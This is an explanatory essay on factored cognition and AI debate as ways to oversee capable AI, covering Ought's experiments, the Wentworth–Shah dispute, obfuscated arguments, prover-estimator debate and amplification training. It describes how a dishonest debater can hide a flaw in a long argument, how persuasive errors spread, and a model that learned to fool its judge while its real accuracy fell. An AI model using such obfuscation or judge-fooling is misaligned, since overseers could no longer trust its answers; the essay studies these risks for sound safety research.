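A question that one person could answer in five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours in Mosaic, which is somewhere between 6 and 24 times as long, and possibly longer. Sessions lasted an hour, so participants finished only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time, and was confident that they could learn to do so reliably with some more practice.

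This is a modest result even if Ought was right. A person can already answer SAT questions quickly, so solving them slowly in a tree would show only that a group can reproduce a familiar skill by working in separate pieces, not that it can do anything its members can't. That is still reasonable to test before trying to exceed the skill. Ought itself said that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not yet reached the hard core of the problem.

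### Limits on text, and oracles

Time limits force people to divide their work, but they also make them rush. Ought found that 90-second turns led to "frantic action", which might make the problem harder than necessary. Rushed workers may misread questions they could have answered with five more minutes, and factored cognition doesn't require them to rush.

Ought therefore became more interested in limiting the amount of text. For example, a workspace might receive and send only 400 characters, or roughly 70 words. The worker can think for as long as he likes but can't read the whole passage or pass a full explanation to someone else. This is a closer test of whether people can work without context. But because one worker can still do a lot of thinking, a model trained by imitation has to learn from longer pieces of human thought.

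Trees were slow to complete, so Ought's other change was to introduce oracles, people with full background information and unlimited budgets who answered some subquestions directly. Researchers learn very little from watching participants spend 40 minutes on a subquestion that everyone agrees people can divide up. An oracle can answer it at once, leaving the other participants to work on the doubtful parts.

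Oracles save a great deal of time, but a successful session with them shows only that people can do the remaining steps when the answers they receive from elsewhere are good. In a full tree, other workers with limited context would supply those answers, and some would be wrong or would miss the point. Someone also has to decide in advance which subquestions are easy to divide. If that judgement is mistaken, the oracle answers a subquestion that the workers in a full tree would have failed to answer.

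In 2019 Ought continued with Mosaic. Its users worked on independent subtasks and saw only their own part of the tree, which made the experiments a closer test of the proposal than the relay. In that year's main experiments, people judged arguments step by step, which is a different task from finding an answer. The relay's organisers acknowledged that their results would matter less if independent subtasks were essential, and they didn't continue the project.

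### Why short turns might be a lasting problem

One critic of factored cognition has suggested why short pieces of work could remain a handicap even for experienced teams. He observes that ordinary thinking also divides problems. Most people can't see the answer to 12 × 17 at once, so they work out 10 × 17 and 2 × 17 and add the results. Someone who thinks about a problem for years does this continually, so their advantage over a worker in a tree must come from something other than not dividing the problem.

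The critic's answer is that understanding grows by alternating between asking questions and answering them. A chess player looks for a good move, notices after several lines that one enemy bishop keeps trapping her queen, and only then asks how to deal with the bishop. She couldn't have asked this useful question at the start. In the critic's simple model, each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction *c* of what it already is. Someone who begins with understanding *f*(0) and goes through *t* questions ends up with

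*f*(*t*) = (1 + *c*)ᵗ *f*(0)

If *c* is 0.1, ten questions multiply understanding by about 2.6, and a hundred multiply it by nearly 14,000. A worker who has time for only ten questions can't get past the factor of 2.6, even if every answer is perfect. Some problems will need more than this, and adding workers below won't help. The worker could ask other people which question to pose next, but a good reply depends on everything the worker has learned so far, which is hard to put into a short message.

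This last difficulty appears in the model as a separate handicap. Workers can pass things to each other only through text. A group can spend a thousand hours on a subquestion, but the person who asked it receives only a written answer, without the intuition the group developed along the way. That person may never hear about a discovery that mattered more to the overall problem than the answer did.

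Nobody has measured *c*, and real progress is much less regular than an exponential curve. The model is most useful for separating causes that the experiments mix together. A relay has no fixed limit on the number of questions, because another player can always take over, but its difficulties with long notes and inherited bugs look like losses in translation. A Mosaic worker with 90 seconds faces both a limit on questions and losses in translation. The model also suggests a test that doesn't appear in Ought's records, which is to vary how many times each worker can ask and receive answers while holding the amount of text constant, and see whether harder problems become solvable.

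### The dispute of 2022

Wentworth published his critique as a deliberately uncharitable statement of his intuitions, and said his considered views were usually kinder. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. HCH's defenders say that everyone in it would be trying to help, whereas real bureaucracies suffer from office politics. Wentworth replied that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, but their organisations still work badly. He thinks good coordination and clean boundaries between people's jobs are scarce.

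Wentworth thought companies had already tested this. He expected a business owner who was herself an expert in contracts to end up with a much better contract than one who had to explain her needs to a lawyer. He had seen the same difference between product designers who could write code and those who had to explain what they wanted to a programmer. People have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries, but he knew of no good general solution.

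Some large projects divide well. Another participant in the debate pointed to chip factories and to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Wentworth's side accepted these examples but said that safety work would need almost every problem to divide, including subproblems that appear only after several divisions. The kernel's programmers also share a background that workers in a factored task lack.

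Wentworth also worried about persuasive errors. A worker far down the tree might ignore his question and instead write a stirring argument about something he says the person at the top urgently needs to know. If the worker above found it convincing, he would pass it on. In a tree with a million workers, if one in 10,000 wrote something like this, there would be a hundred such messages. Even if everyone were honest, workers at each level would forward the messages they found most convincing, so those would travel furthest whether or not they were true.

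Shah answered that AI systems in a tree would have less reason to engage in politics than a company's employees, because they would all be copies of one system trained to do the task. Shah added that developers could prepare a far more elaborate way for them to work together. If a complicated protocol takes 100 hours to teach to one person, teaching it to 1,000 employees takes 100,000 hours, whereas a developer could teach it to one model and then copy that model.

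Affable, one of Ought's side projects, shows how easily software can repeat a procedure. The question-answering program, written by Derek Elkins, records what a person does with a question and repeats it for similar questions. After Elkins used it to work through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal language that can express any computation, Affable could evaluate every other expression in the language without further help. However, the lambda calculus has exact rules, and nobody has comparable rules for deciding what an author meant.

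Shah also pointed out that after 100 rounds of iterated amplification in which each agent asks two subquestions, the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 10³⁰. He thought the approximation would probably be relatively bad, but that such a large group could use strategies that no human organisation can.

Wentworth accepted the point about protocols, but he thought that if protocols were supposed to make the difference, they should be central to the proposals and testing them on people should be a priority. He credited Ought with doing some of this. He was less impressed by the other two points. He argued that a model that imitates people would also imitate their habits, including hiding evidence against their own answers. Bureaucracies also seem to get worse as they grow, and he saw no reason to expect that trend to reverse at some enormous scale. Shah conceded that size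 helps only if a larger group does at least slightly better than a smaller one to begin with. He also agreed that the spread of persuasive errors could become a major problem, but he knew of no good evidence that it would make teams worthless.

Shah thought a group of his own copies would do far better than he could alone, once they had time to develop a protocol. Wentworth said the same about a small team of copies of himself, but he imagined them working together in person and talking freely, which workers in a tree can't do. Their agreement supports the idea that copies can usefully cooperate, but it doesn't show whether they can do so in short, isolated pieces of work.

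### Shared goals and hidden information

Wei Dai questioned whether companies were good evidence. Economists who study why firms exist, and why markets waste resources, assume that people have different interests. Dai argued that if everyone wanted the same thing, most of the inefficiency those theories describe would disappear. For example, employees would have no reason to claim credit for other people's work. Dai was sceptical of HCH himself, but he thought Wentworth hadn't explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour wouldn't be enough.

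Wentworth replied that coordination is hard mainly because people lack information. He had worked at startups with about 20 employees where hardly anyone tried to take undue credit, yet they had plenty of coordination problems. Prices are useful because people can learn from them what something costs someone else, which is worth knowing even when everybody is on the same side.

Another participant supported him with a story about a shared house early in the Covid pandemic. The housemates spent hours every week negotiating which activities were safe enough. Then they agreed that anyone could do anything, as long as they estimated the risk and paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The negotiations largely stopped. The housemates had always trusted each other to be honest, but none of them could easily judge how much an activity was worth to someone else.

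Dai agreed that prices could help in such cases. He answered that work which is merely detailed and costly may not be a problem for a system with unlimited free labour, while conflicting interests cause a different kind of loss. This is a reasonable defence of HCH as an ideal, but people building a real tree, or developers training a model, have to pay for the labour.

An engineer in the same discussion gave a more specific reason for pessimism. He had been on many teams of ten that designed better devices than any member could have designed alone. The members constantly explained things to each other, until everyone understood much of everyone else's work. Sometimes the best answer to a problem with a laser was a different algorithm, or a problem with a chip disappeared when someone realised that the customer needed something slightly different. He thought such a project would fail if 100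 people each spent a tenth of the time on it, because no one would know enough to notice these connections.

The engineer's argument applies most directly to Mosaic's tree, where a worker can't notice that someone else's question has become unnecessary. Trees can partly make up for this by letting workers return to a question after seeing new answers, or follow a pointer to work done elsewhere. But both additions give workers more context and make the tree more like the engineer's team.

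### What the experiments can decide

The relay is some evidence for Wentworth's view, in the exchange with Dai, that information is the main difficulty. The players were volunteers who wanted to solve the puzzle and had little to gain by misleading each other, but they still repeated work, inherited bugs and spent whole turns reading. Conflicting interests can't explain much of that. The relay doesn't refute Shah, who was describing identical copies that had prepared together, because its players were strangers of very different ability with no agreed protocol.

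The relay didn't test Wentworth's worry about persuasive errors. Players never had to choose between rival messages, and the Project Euler website checked each answer, so a convincing wrong one gained nothing. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if workers could run experiments to keep the tree in touch with reality, as another participant suggested. The relay already had a check of this kind at the end of each puzzle. Persuasive errors would be a greater danger on questions with no answer key, but neither of the 2018 experiments used such questions to look for them.

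Wentworth relied on one relay participant, who told him that the shared document was mostly useless and that people kept repeating each other's work. Eventually someone, supposedly the same person most times, would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought this basically matched Ought's results. The account fits the complaints about long notes, but not the Prize Strings chain, where players built on earlier turns.

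The overall figures don't show how typical either case was. Players solved four puzzles in 281 turns, or about 1.4 percent per turn. If the notes had been worthless and each new player had a 1.4 percent chance of solving the puzzle unaided, a chain of seven players would have succeeded about 9 percent of the time, close to the relay's actual rate of 10 percent. But a team that made slow cumulative progress and usually stopped too early could have had the same success rate.

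A fairly easy control could have distinguished these possibilities. Half the chains would have run as they did, while in the other half every player would have received the original puzzle with no notes or code. If the chains with notes solved no more puzzles, the players had gained nothing from each other's work. A third group of players, each working alone for the same total time as a chain, would have shown how much dividing the work hurt performance, even if the notes helped.

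## Could people who see only one step judge a whole argument?

In the relay and in Mosaic, participants had to find an answer. In Ought's main 2019 experiments, people only had to check the steps of an argument that someone else had written for an answer, which looked easier.

Checking an answer is often much less work than finding one. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 may take dozens of attempts, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use this principle from the theory of computation to motivate the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In the kind of debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018), the judge usually reads the whole exchange. Factored evaluation is more demanding because each judge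 sees only one step.

It also applies the principle to questions where checking is much less exact than it is for multiplication. For example, a judge who reads two sentences from a film review has no procedure for deciding what the critic meant.

### Claims about film reviews

Ought published its results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. In each trial, an Ought employee acting as the expert read a whole Roger Ebert film review. The expert wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true or at least 90 percent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using a few subclaims, each supported by short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotations to rebut each step.

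The judges never saw the review, which could run to about 5,000 characters. Each judge saw a few hundred characters. At depth 0 they saw only the claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2 the argument had several steps, which different judges assessed. Some saw one subclaim and its quotations, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. Every judge at this depth also saw the rebuttal quotations for their step.

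A claim passed only if every step passed. Ought built 51 of these argument trees and analysed the 49 for which at least four people had judged each step. Of these, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgements across the three depths. The depth-2 trees averaged 4.2 steps.

To turn several people's ratings of a step into one verdict, Ought had to choose which rating to use (such as the lowest or the median) and how high it had to be. It chose both after seeing the data, separately for each depth, to get the highest recall (the share of true claims that passed) while keeping precision (the share of passed claims that were true) above 80 percent.

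| Depth | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (claim only) | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1 (claim and quotations) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 2 (claim, subclaims and quotations) | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.42 |

Always answering "false" would have scored 0.51. At depth 2, ten of the 24 true claims passed, compared with one of the 25 false claims. If Ought had fixed its settings in advance, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 500 tries.

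But the settings were chosen to make the results look good, and depth 0 gives a rough idea of how much that raises accuracy. Judges there had no basis for judging the claims. Their median estimate was 50 percent for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they guessed correctly for only 20 of the 51 trees. Fitting the settings still produced an accuracy of 0.55. Ought also reported three other settings, which gave accuracies of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.55. The last required a median rating above 75 percent, which would have been a natural choice beforehand, and anyone who had made it would have concluded that checking arguments in pieces hardly works.

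The results depended so much on the settings because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read. The average rating was usually above 50 percent even for steps supporting false claims, so averaging the ratings would have accepted many of those claims.

The experiment is decent evidence that people can learn something about a claim from single steps, but much weaker evidence that dividing an argument further helps. At depth 2 the method classified 34 of 49 claims correctly, against 33 of 51 at depth 1, and Ought said its results didn't show whether the two depths differed significantly. Some of the depth-2 judges also had more text to read. For factored evaluation to work on arguments much larger than these, going from one step to several has to clearly improve the results.

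### Why sound arguments failed

Requiring every step to pass protects against false claims, since judges can stop an argument for one at any step, but it also means that a sound argument fails if they wrongly reject a single step. If the judgements of different steps are independent, a recall of 0.42 on arguments averaging 4.2 steps implies that judges approved about 81 percent of sound steps. At the same rate, only about 12 percent of sound ten-step arguments would pass, and fewer than 2 percent of those with 20 steps. To pass 90 percent of sound arguments in trees of the size Ought used, judges would have to approve 97.5 percent of sound steps.

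The steps in a real argument aren't independent. Several steps in one tree may fail because the same expert chose a vague claim, in which case longer arguments would fail less often than this calculation suggests. Ought could also change its settings as the trees grew, which is how recall could be slightly higher at depth 2 than at depth 1, where there was only one step to pass.

The best setting at depth 2 was unusually strict about disagreement but otherwise lenient. It accepted a claim only if the 1st percentile of the ratings, which is practically the lowest rating, was above 23 percent. A depth-2 tree received about 32 ratings, so one very sceptical judge could cause a claim to be rejected. Asking more people usually makes a verdict more reliable, but under this rule it also adds more people who could each cause a rejection.

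Ought deliberately accepted low recall because it cared most about keeping false claims out. That priority is sensible if accepting a claim leads to an irreversible action. But with recall that low, people would reject more than half of sound arguments, even when the arguments had only about four steps.

Some of these failures were not the judges' fault. Ought examined the errors at a middling setting, which accepted a claim if its 25th-percentile rating was above 50 percent. Twelve true claims failed. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially in eight of these cases, and in six the evidence was too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. For example, a critic may show that a film is avant-garde by describing its scenes for two paragraphs without using the word. A reader of both paragraphs would understand this, but someone who sees only three short quotations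 from them may not.

### The high-school activists

Nine false claims passed under the same setting, although the accuracy Ought gives for it, 0.59, implies eight. One of them was that a film "features a group of high-school activists". Its supporting quotations described the activists as "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film as "a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these lines could reasonably take the characters for teenagers. Ebert meant that they were immature adults, as anyone who read the whole review could tell, partly because it mentions that one of them has graduated from college.

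The second expert knew this but couldn't fit it into a 200-character rebuttal, because the evidence was spread across several remarks in the review. Ought describes the general pattern as a claim that is more than 60 percent likely to be true given the quotation alone, but less than 10 percent likely given the whole review.

To move a judge from 60 percent to 10 percent, the rebuttal has to change the odds from 3 to 2 in favour of the claim to 9 to 1 against, a factor of 13.5. If each passing remark in the review were twice as likely to appear if the activists are adults, the expert would need four such remarks (2⁴ = 16), with enough surrounding text for a stranger to see what each one implies. A longer limit would solve this case, but a longer document could contain more relevant remarks, spread further apart, and a judge who reads them all is no longer working without context.

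Another false claim passed because judges overlooked missing evidence. The claim was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad to see its political statement reach a worldwide audience. The subclaims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutting expert could see the gap but could not point it out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no quotation shows that evidence is absent. Judges made this kind of mistake in eight of the nine trees.

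Ought suggested, but hadn't tried, letting experts rebut a step with a claim of their own, which would need its own support and could be rebutted in turn. A later experiment with a related design isn't encouraging. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions (2022)* gave people with limited access to a passage an argument for each of two answers and then counter-arguments, but they answered no more accurately than without them.

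Ought eventually wanted to use trees of depth 5 and to judge claims about whole collections of books. Wei Dai later commented under *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) that the results didn't seem very conclusive and that he couldn't find any more recent ones.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In Ought's trees, someone who had read the review usually knew what was wrong with a bad argument. In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano described arguments for which this isn't true. Barnes and her colleagues had been running debates between people about physics problems, with judges who knew little physics. Judges had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong to qualify.

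The team kept finding tricks that helped dishonest debaters, and changed the rules to stop them. When debaters exploited ambiguous wording, for example, the team allowed cross-examination. A teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to explain what a statement meant, so a debater couldn't change its meaning later. None of the changes stopped one trick, in which a dishonest debater built a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

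For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that 8,051 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is just under 90. So she argues that it has no factor from 2 to 45, and none from 46 to 89. The second statement is false because 83 is a factor. Her opponent can find this factor with some arithmetic and then ask the judge to check one division.

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048 instead, a 617-digit number built to be extremely hard to factor. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know the argument is wrong somewhere, but neither can tell which range contains a factor. The debater making the argument can keep dividing the ranges, and whichever one her opponent challenges will almost certainly contain no factors.

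Dishonest debaters don't need large numbers for this. Suppose one has to defend the false claim that glass is a metal. She picks a digit of pi so far along that nobody has computed it, and makes two statements:

1. The digit is even.
2. If the digit is even, glass is a metal.

Together these imply her claim, and exactly one of them is false: the second if the digit is even, the first if it is odd. Barnes and Christiano show that she can divide each statement again in a similar way, using another coin-flip fact each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 statements, one of which is false, and all are equally suspect.

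No judge would be fooled by the digits of pi, so in a real debate the debater would choose subclaims that sound relevant. For example, she might choose one that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct arguments like this for every physics question they had been studying, but their evidence comes from their own attempts. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was that they hadn't done so systematically.

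An honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument, and the judge can't easily tell the two cases apart. The judge must therefore either accept the objection and reject many correct long arguments, or ignore it and accept obfuscated ones.

Spot checks help only with certain arguments. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5 percent chance of finding it. If the argument is redundant enough to fail only when at least 100 steps are wrong, 50 checks will expose a failed argument more than 99 percent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could rely on arguments that are small or robust in this way, but that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

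Checking every step would find the flaw, provided that judges recognise it when they see it. Ought's judges did check every step, which was feasible because there were only four. With 1,024 steps, even a small rate of mistaken objections would cause nearly every sound argument to be rejected. Writing out all the steps may also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that a computation an AI can do quickly may become far too long when expanded into steps a person can judge.

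The problem also affects iterated amplification, where the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is dividing a question into subquestions that include some the model can't answer. In the discussion below their post, the team explained that people can't always tell a tree with such a division and a wrong answer from a good tree with a right one without unpacking the whole tree, which iterated amplification was designed to make unnecessary.

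### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a first answer, doubly-efficient debate, which requires the debater to write out the full argument in a form that people can judge. This leaves the debater nowhere to hide a flaw, but it gives up the advantage of examining only a small part of a huge argument tree. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to keep that advantage by changing what the honest side has to do.

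In their protocol a prover, Alice, divides a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, states how probable he thinks each subclaim is, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks his probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low. She divides that subclaim, and the process repeats until it reaches one simple statement, which a person judges. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, and loses if she got the direction wrong.

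Suppose that Alice obfuscates with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither of them knows which. Bob says that each is 90 percent likely to be true but that they can't all be true, so he still rejects her main claim. Alice can bet that 90 percent is too low for some subclaim, and suppose a person then judges it directly. Nine times in ten it is true and she gains 0.1. One time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9. Her expected gain is

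0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Alice also gains nothing on average by betting in the other direction. Hiding the flaw from everyone made her argument hard to refute in an ordinary debate, but here it leaves her unable to show that Bob's estimates are wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that requires comparable effort and keeps her average reward close to what her correct answers alone would earn. An honest Alice can earn a positive reward whatever Bob does, if she knows the right answer to every subclaim and can find a stable way to divide the question.

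### Which arguments are stable

Stability means that small errors in the subclaims can't have large effects on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may change with probability at most

ρ × ε

where ρ is a number that measures how sensitive the argument is. Say a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all studies would have to flip, which is a quarter of those in favour. Choosing which ones at random gives each supporting study a 25 percent chance of being wrong and changes the conclusion for certain, so ρ is 4.

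An argument fails much more easily when all ten of its steps must hold. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 10 percent chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10, the number of steps. Ought's rule that every step must pass has this form.

The size of ρ matters because the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels in the tree. With ten steps at each of three levels, all of them required, ρᵈ is 1,000. The bottom of the tree also has 1,000 statements, so the protocol would save no work over checking them all.

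When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting it, even if it is sound and both debaters know the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is necessary because the protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The method needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Ought made a similar trade-off when it accepted low recall in return for high precision. This reply to the obfuscated arguments problem therefore stops debaters from gaining an advantage through obfuscation, but it doesn't let people rely on the long, delicate and correct arguments that Barnes and Christiano also wanted them to be able to trust. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that such arguments occur mainly in fields like mathematics, where software can check a proof.

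Their guarantee has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still get an individual one wrong. The bound on Bob's effort contains a factor of 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims at each division. With two subclaims this is 64, and with ten it is over a billion. The proof shows only that a good strategy for Bob exists. Constructing one as the proof does requires the true answers, so a developer has to hope that training finds something similar. The proof also assumes that the person's judgement at the bottom of the tree is correct, but Ought's judges disagreed widely about steps only a few hundred characters long.

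According to a July 2026 revision, an earlier preprint defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. Three researchers who have since joined the paper found and fixed the mistake.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol. Bob can either pick a subclaim to pursue or win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of the studies support her, at least a sixth of all studies must be misdescribed, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her when he checks one supporting study at random. If she claims 50 out of 99, a single error could change the result, so Bob objects that her argument is too sensitive instead of checking all 50.

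With 99 studies at each of three levels, a full search would cover 970,299 statements. Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of reaching a false one in a single debate, so in about 190 debates he has a 95 percent chance of reaching one at least once. The guarantee now holds for each question separately, and Bob doesn't need a different strategy for every possible Alice.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better as long as it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions. If the best available argument is very sensitive, finding a flaw in it requires a nearly exhaustive search. This supports Barnes and Christiano's conclusion about small and robust arguments, at least within the mathematical model. A substantially better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

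### Attempts to train debaters

In most experiments that train AI debaters, the judge sees the whole exchange, so these experiments test whether criticism helps a judge but not whether people can check isolated steps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear improvement in judges' accuracy from training debaters.

In a 2026 Google DeepMind experiment on competition mathematics, one model, Alice, proposed a solution, another, Bob, criticised it, and a language model judged the exchange. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that when they trained Alice without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while Alice's real accuracy peaked and then fell, because Alice was learning to fool the judge. With Bob present, Alice's accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there, closing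 about 45 percent of the gap to a model trained with the correct answers.

Unlike Ought's rebutting experts, Bob could say in his own words what was wrong with a solution. He abused this freedom by writing in capitals, calling the flaws catastrophic and demanding that the judge reject the solution. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of his visible criticism, accuracy collapsed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate did better than having a single AI adviser argue its case, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

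Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, were the first to try training models in prover-estimator debate. They used questions about passages several thousand words long, and their main models had one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The prover argued that a given answer was correct, and a stronger language model judged the final subclaim. They trained the estimator on labels for the subclaims and the prover on rewards based on the stronger model's verdicts.

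Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator kept answering close to 50 percent.

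Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn from training, rather than to the models' size. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a prover that can't divide a claim sensibly doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions, and a larger model might meet them. They also say that the result doesn't refute prover-estimator debate and that they never measured obfuscation. They propose to test for obfuscation on deep trees with hidden flaws once the models can learn from ordinary questions.

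## Could a model be trained by repeated amplification and distillation?

Iterated amplification did better in its first training experiments than prover-estimator debate did in Guan and Hou's experiments, but only on tasks that a hand-written program could divide perfectly. In the main trial with human feedback on natural text, OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise books in pieces but never distilled the process into a model that summarises a book in one pass. Nobody appears to have published a run of the full method that Christiano described, in which people divide hard real-world tasks and a model learns from the results over many rounds.

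### Five toy tasks

Christiano and colleagues trained a separate model on each of five tasks, including the permutation task described earlier. In each task, the model received a list of facts, such as the links in a network, and a question whose answer depended on many of them. A program, instead of a person, used a fixed rule to divide each question into smaller ones.

| Task | Question | How the program divides it | Queries to the program |
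|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does *x* end up after *k* steps? | Take half the steps, then half again | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable? | Find the values of the two variables in its definition, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values for all strings matching 0??1?0 add up to? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first "?", and add the two sums | 10,000 |
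| Union find | Which label belongs to the group containing *x*? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from *x* to *y*? | Find the first point on the route, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

The learner was a small transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, trained from scratch. The program could look up individual facts, such as where the permutation sends one number, and always received the true answer. It sent every other subquestion to the learner. Training started with small problems, such as permutations of eight elements, and moved on to larger ones whenever the learner matched at least 85 percent of its training answers.

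For comparison, the researchers also trained models by ordinary supervised learning, using the true answer to every question. The amplified models solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown in training. This is a good result because they were never given the true answer to a hard question. Everything they learned beyond the look-ups came from answers that earlier versions of the models had helped to produce.

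Iterated amplification needed far fewer outside examples than supervised learning but twice as much computation, because it had to produce its own training answers. Each answer took three to ten calls to the learner and to the model that imitated the program, and the system trained on each answer only about ten times before discarding it.

The experiments depended on a good rule for dividing the questions, so they couldn't show whether people can divide real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy divisions people would make. The rule for dividing permutation questions fits on two lines and always applies, but someone comparing two transit systems has no such rule and may divide the question differently each time.

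The researchers also chose the practice questions so that every subquestion would come up often enough for the learner to master it. That was easy for permutations, where a question about 40 steps leads to one about 20 and then one about 10. In a realistic project, the developer would have to predict what kinds of subquestions people might ask.

### Proposals for harder tasks

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed three projects that would go beyond these tasks. One would train a model on high-school mathematics. For example, let *g*(*y*) = *y* − 2 and *f*(*x*) = *x* · *g*(*x*) + 3*x*³. To find the derivative of *f* at *x* = 1, the model could take three steps:

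1. Write *f* as a polynomial: 3*x*³ + *x*² − 2*x*.
2. Differentiate it: 9*x*² + 2*x* − 2.
3. Put in *x* = 1: 9.

A transformer trained on correct answers scored 76 percent on a set of such questions, but only 50 percent when the quantities went beyond the range in its training data. Evans and colleagues hoped that dividing the questions would help especially with the larger quantities.

Another project concerned neural program interpretation, in which a network learns to carry out the steps of a computer program. Programs already divide tasks into procedures that call further procedures, so they can supply plenty of examples of decomposition. Most earlier work had tried to make networks follow a program's steps, but Evans and colleagues wanted to compress long computations into a single pass. They expected this to be difficult because the compressed model would make errors, usually larger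 ones on unfamiliar inputs, which would cause problems in later rounds of training.

The remaining project would let a model decide how much work to do. The model would give its quick answer if it was confident of it, and otherwise divide the question and take longer. This would limit the damage from imperfect distillation if the model's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

Distillation is sometimes impossible. A tree of subquestions can multiply two very long numbers exactly, but as Evans and colleagues pointed out, a small network can't learn to do this in one pass, even from correct answers. More generally, a tree that grows exponentially may involve more computation than any single pass can reproduce. But an imperfect copy can be good enough. AlphaZero's network plays very well even though it doesn't reproduce perfect play.

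Evans and colleagues weren't working on the projects themselves but hoped others would. Ought's October 2019 update, *What we do and why*, lists them as ideas for interested researchers and gives no results. No results seem to have been published since as part of these projects, although later experiments in which models taught themselves arithmetic addressed some of the same questions.

Ought's machine-learning work in 2019 dealt only with dividing questions and combining answers. Its researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to break up questions such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system sent the subquestions to Google, combined the results, and answered about 30 percent of the questions correctly. On estimation problems, such as how much all the world's beards weigh, GPT-2's steps matched people's only 15 percent of the time.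 Ought called this weak initial evidence that language models could learn to divide questions. GPT-2 was far less capable than current models, so we can infer little from its low scores about what a model could learn now.

### Summarising whole books

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, moved from toy problems to summarizing novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They described their approach as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of dividing the task.

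Software cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens (a token is a short word or part of a longer one). OpenAI's language model GPT-3 summarised each passage. The software then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and GPT-3 summarised each group. After about three rounds, a single summary of the whole book remained.

The trial avoided one of the hardest parts of factored cognition because nobody had to decide how to divide a book. The model also had more context than strict factored cognition would allow, since it received each piece along with as many summaries of the earlier text as would fit.

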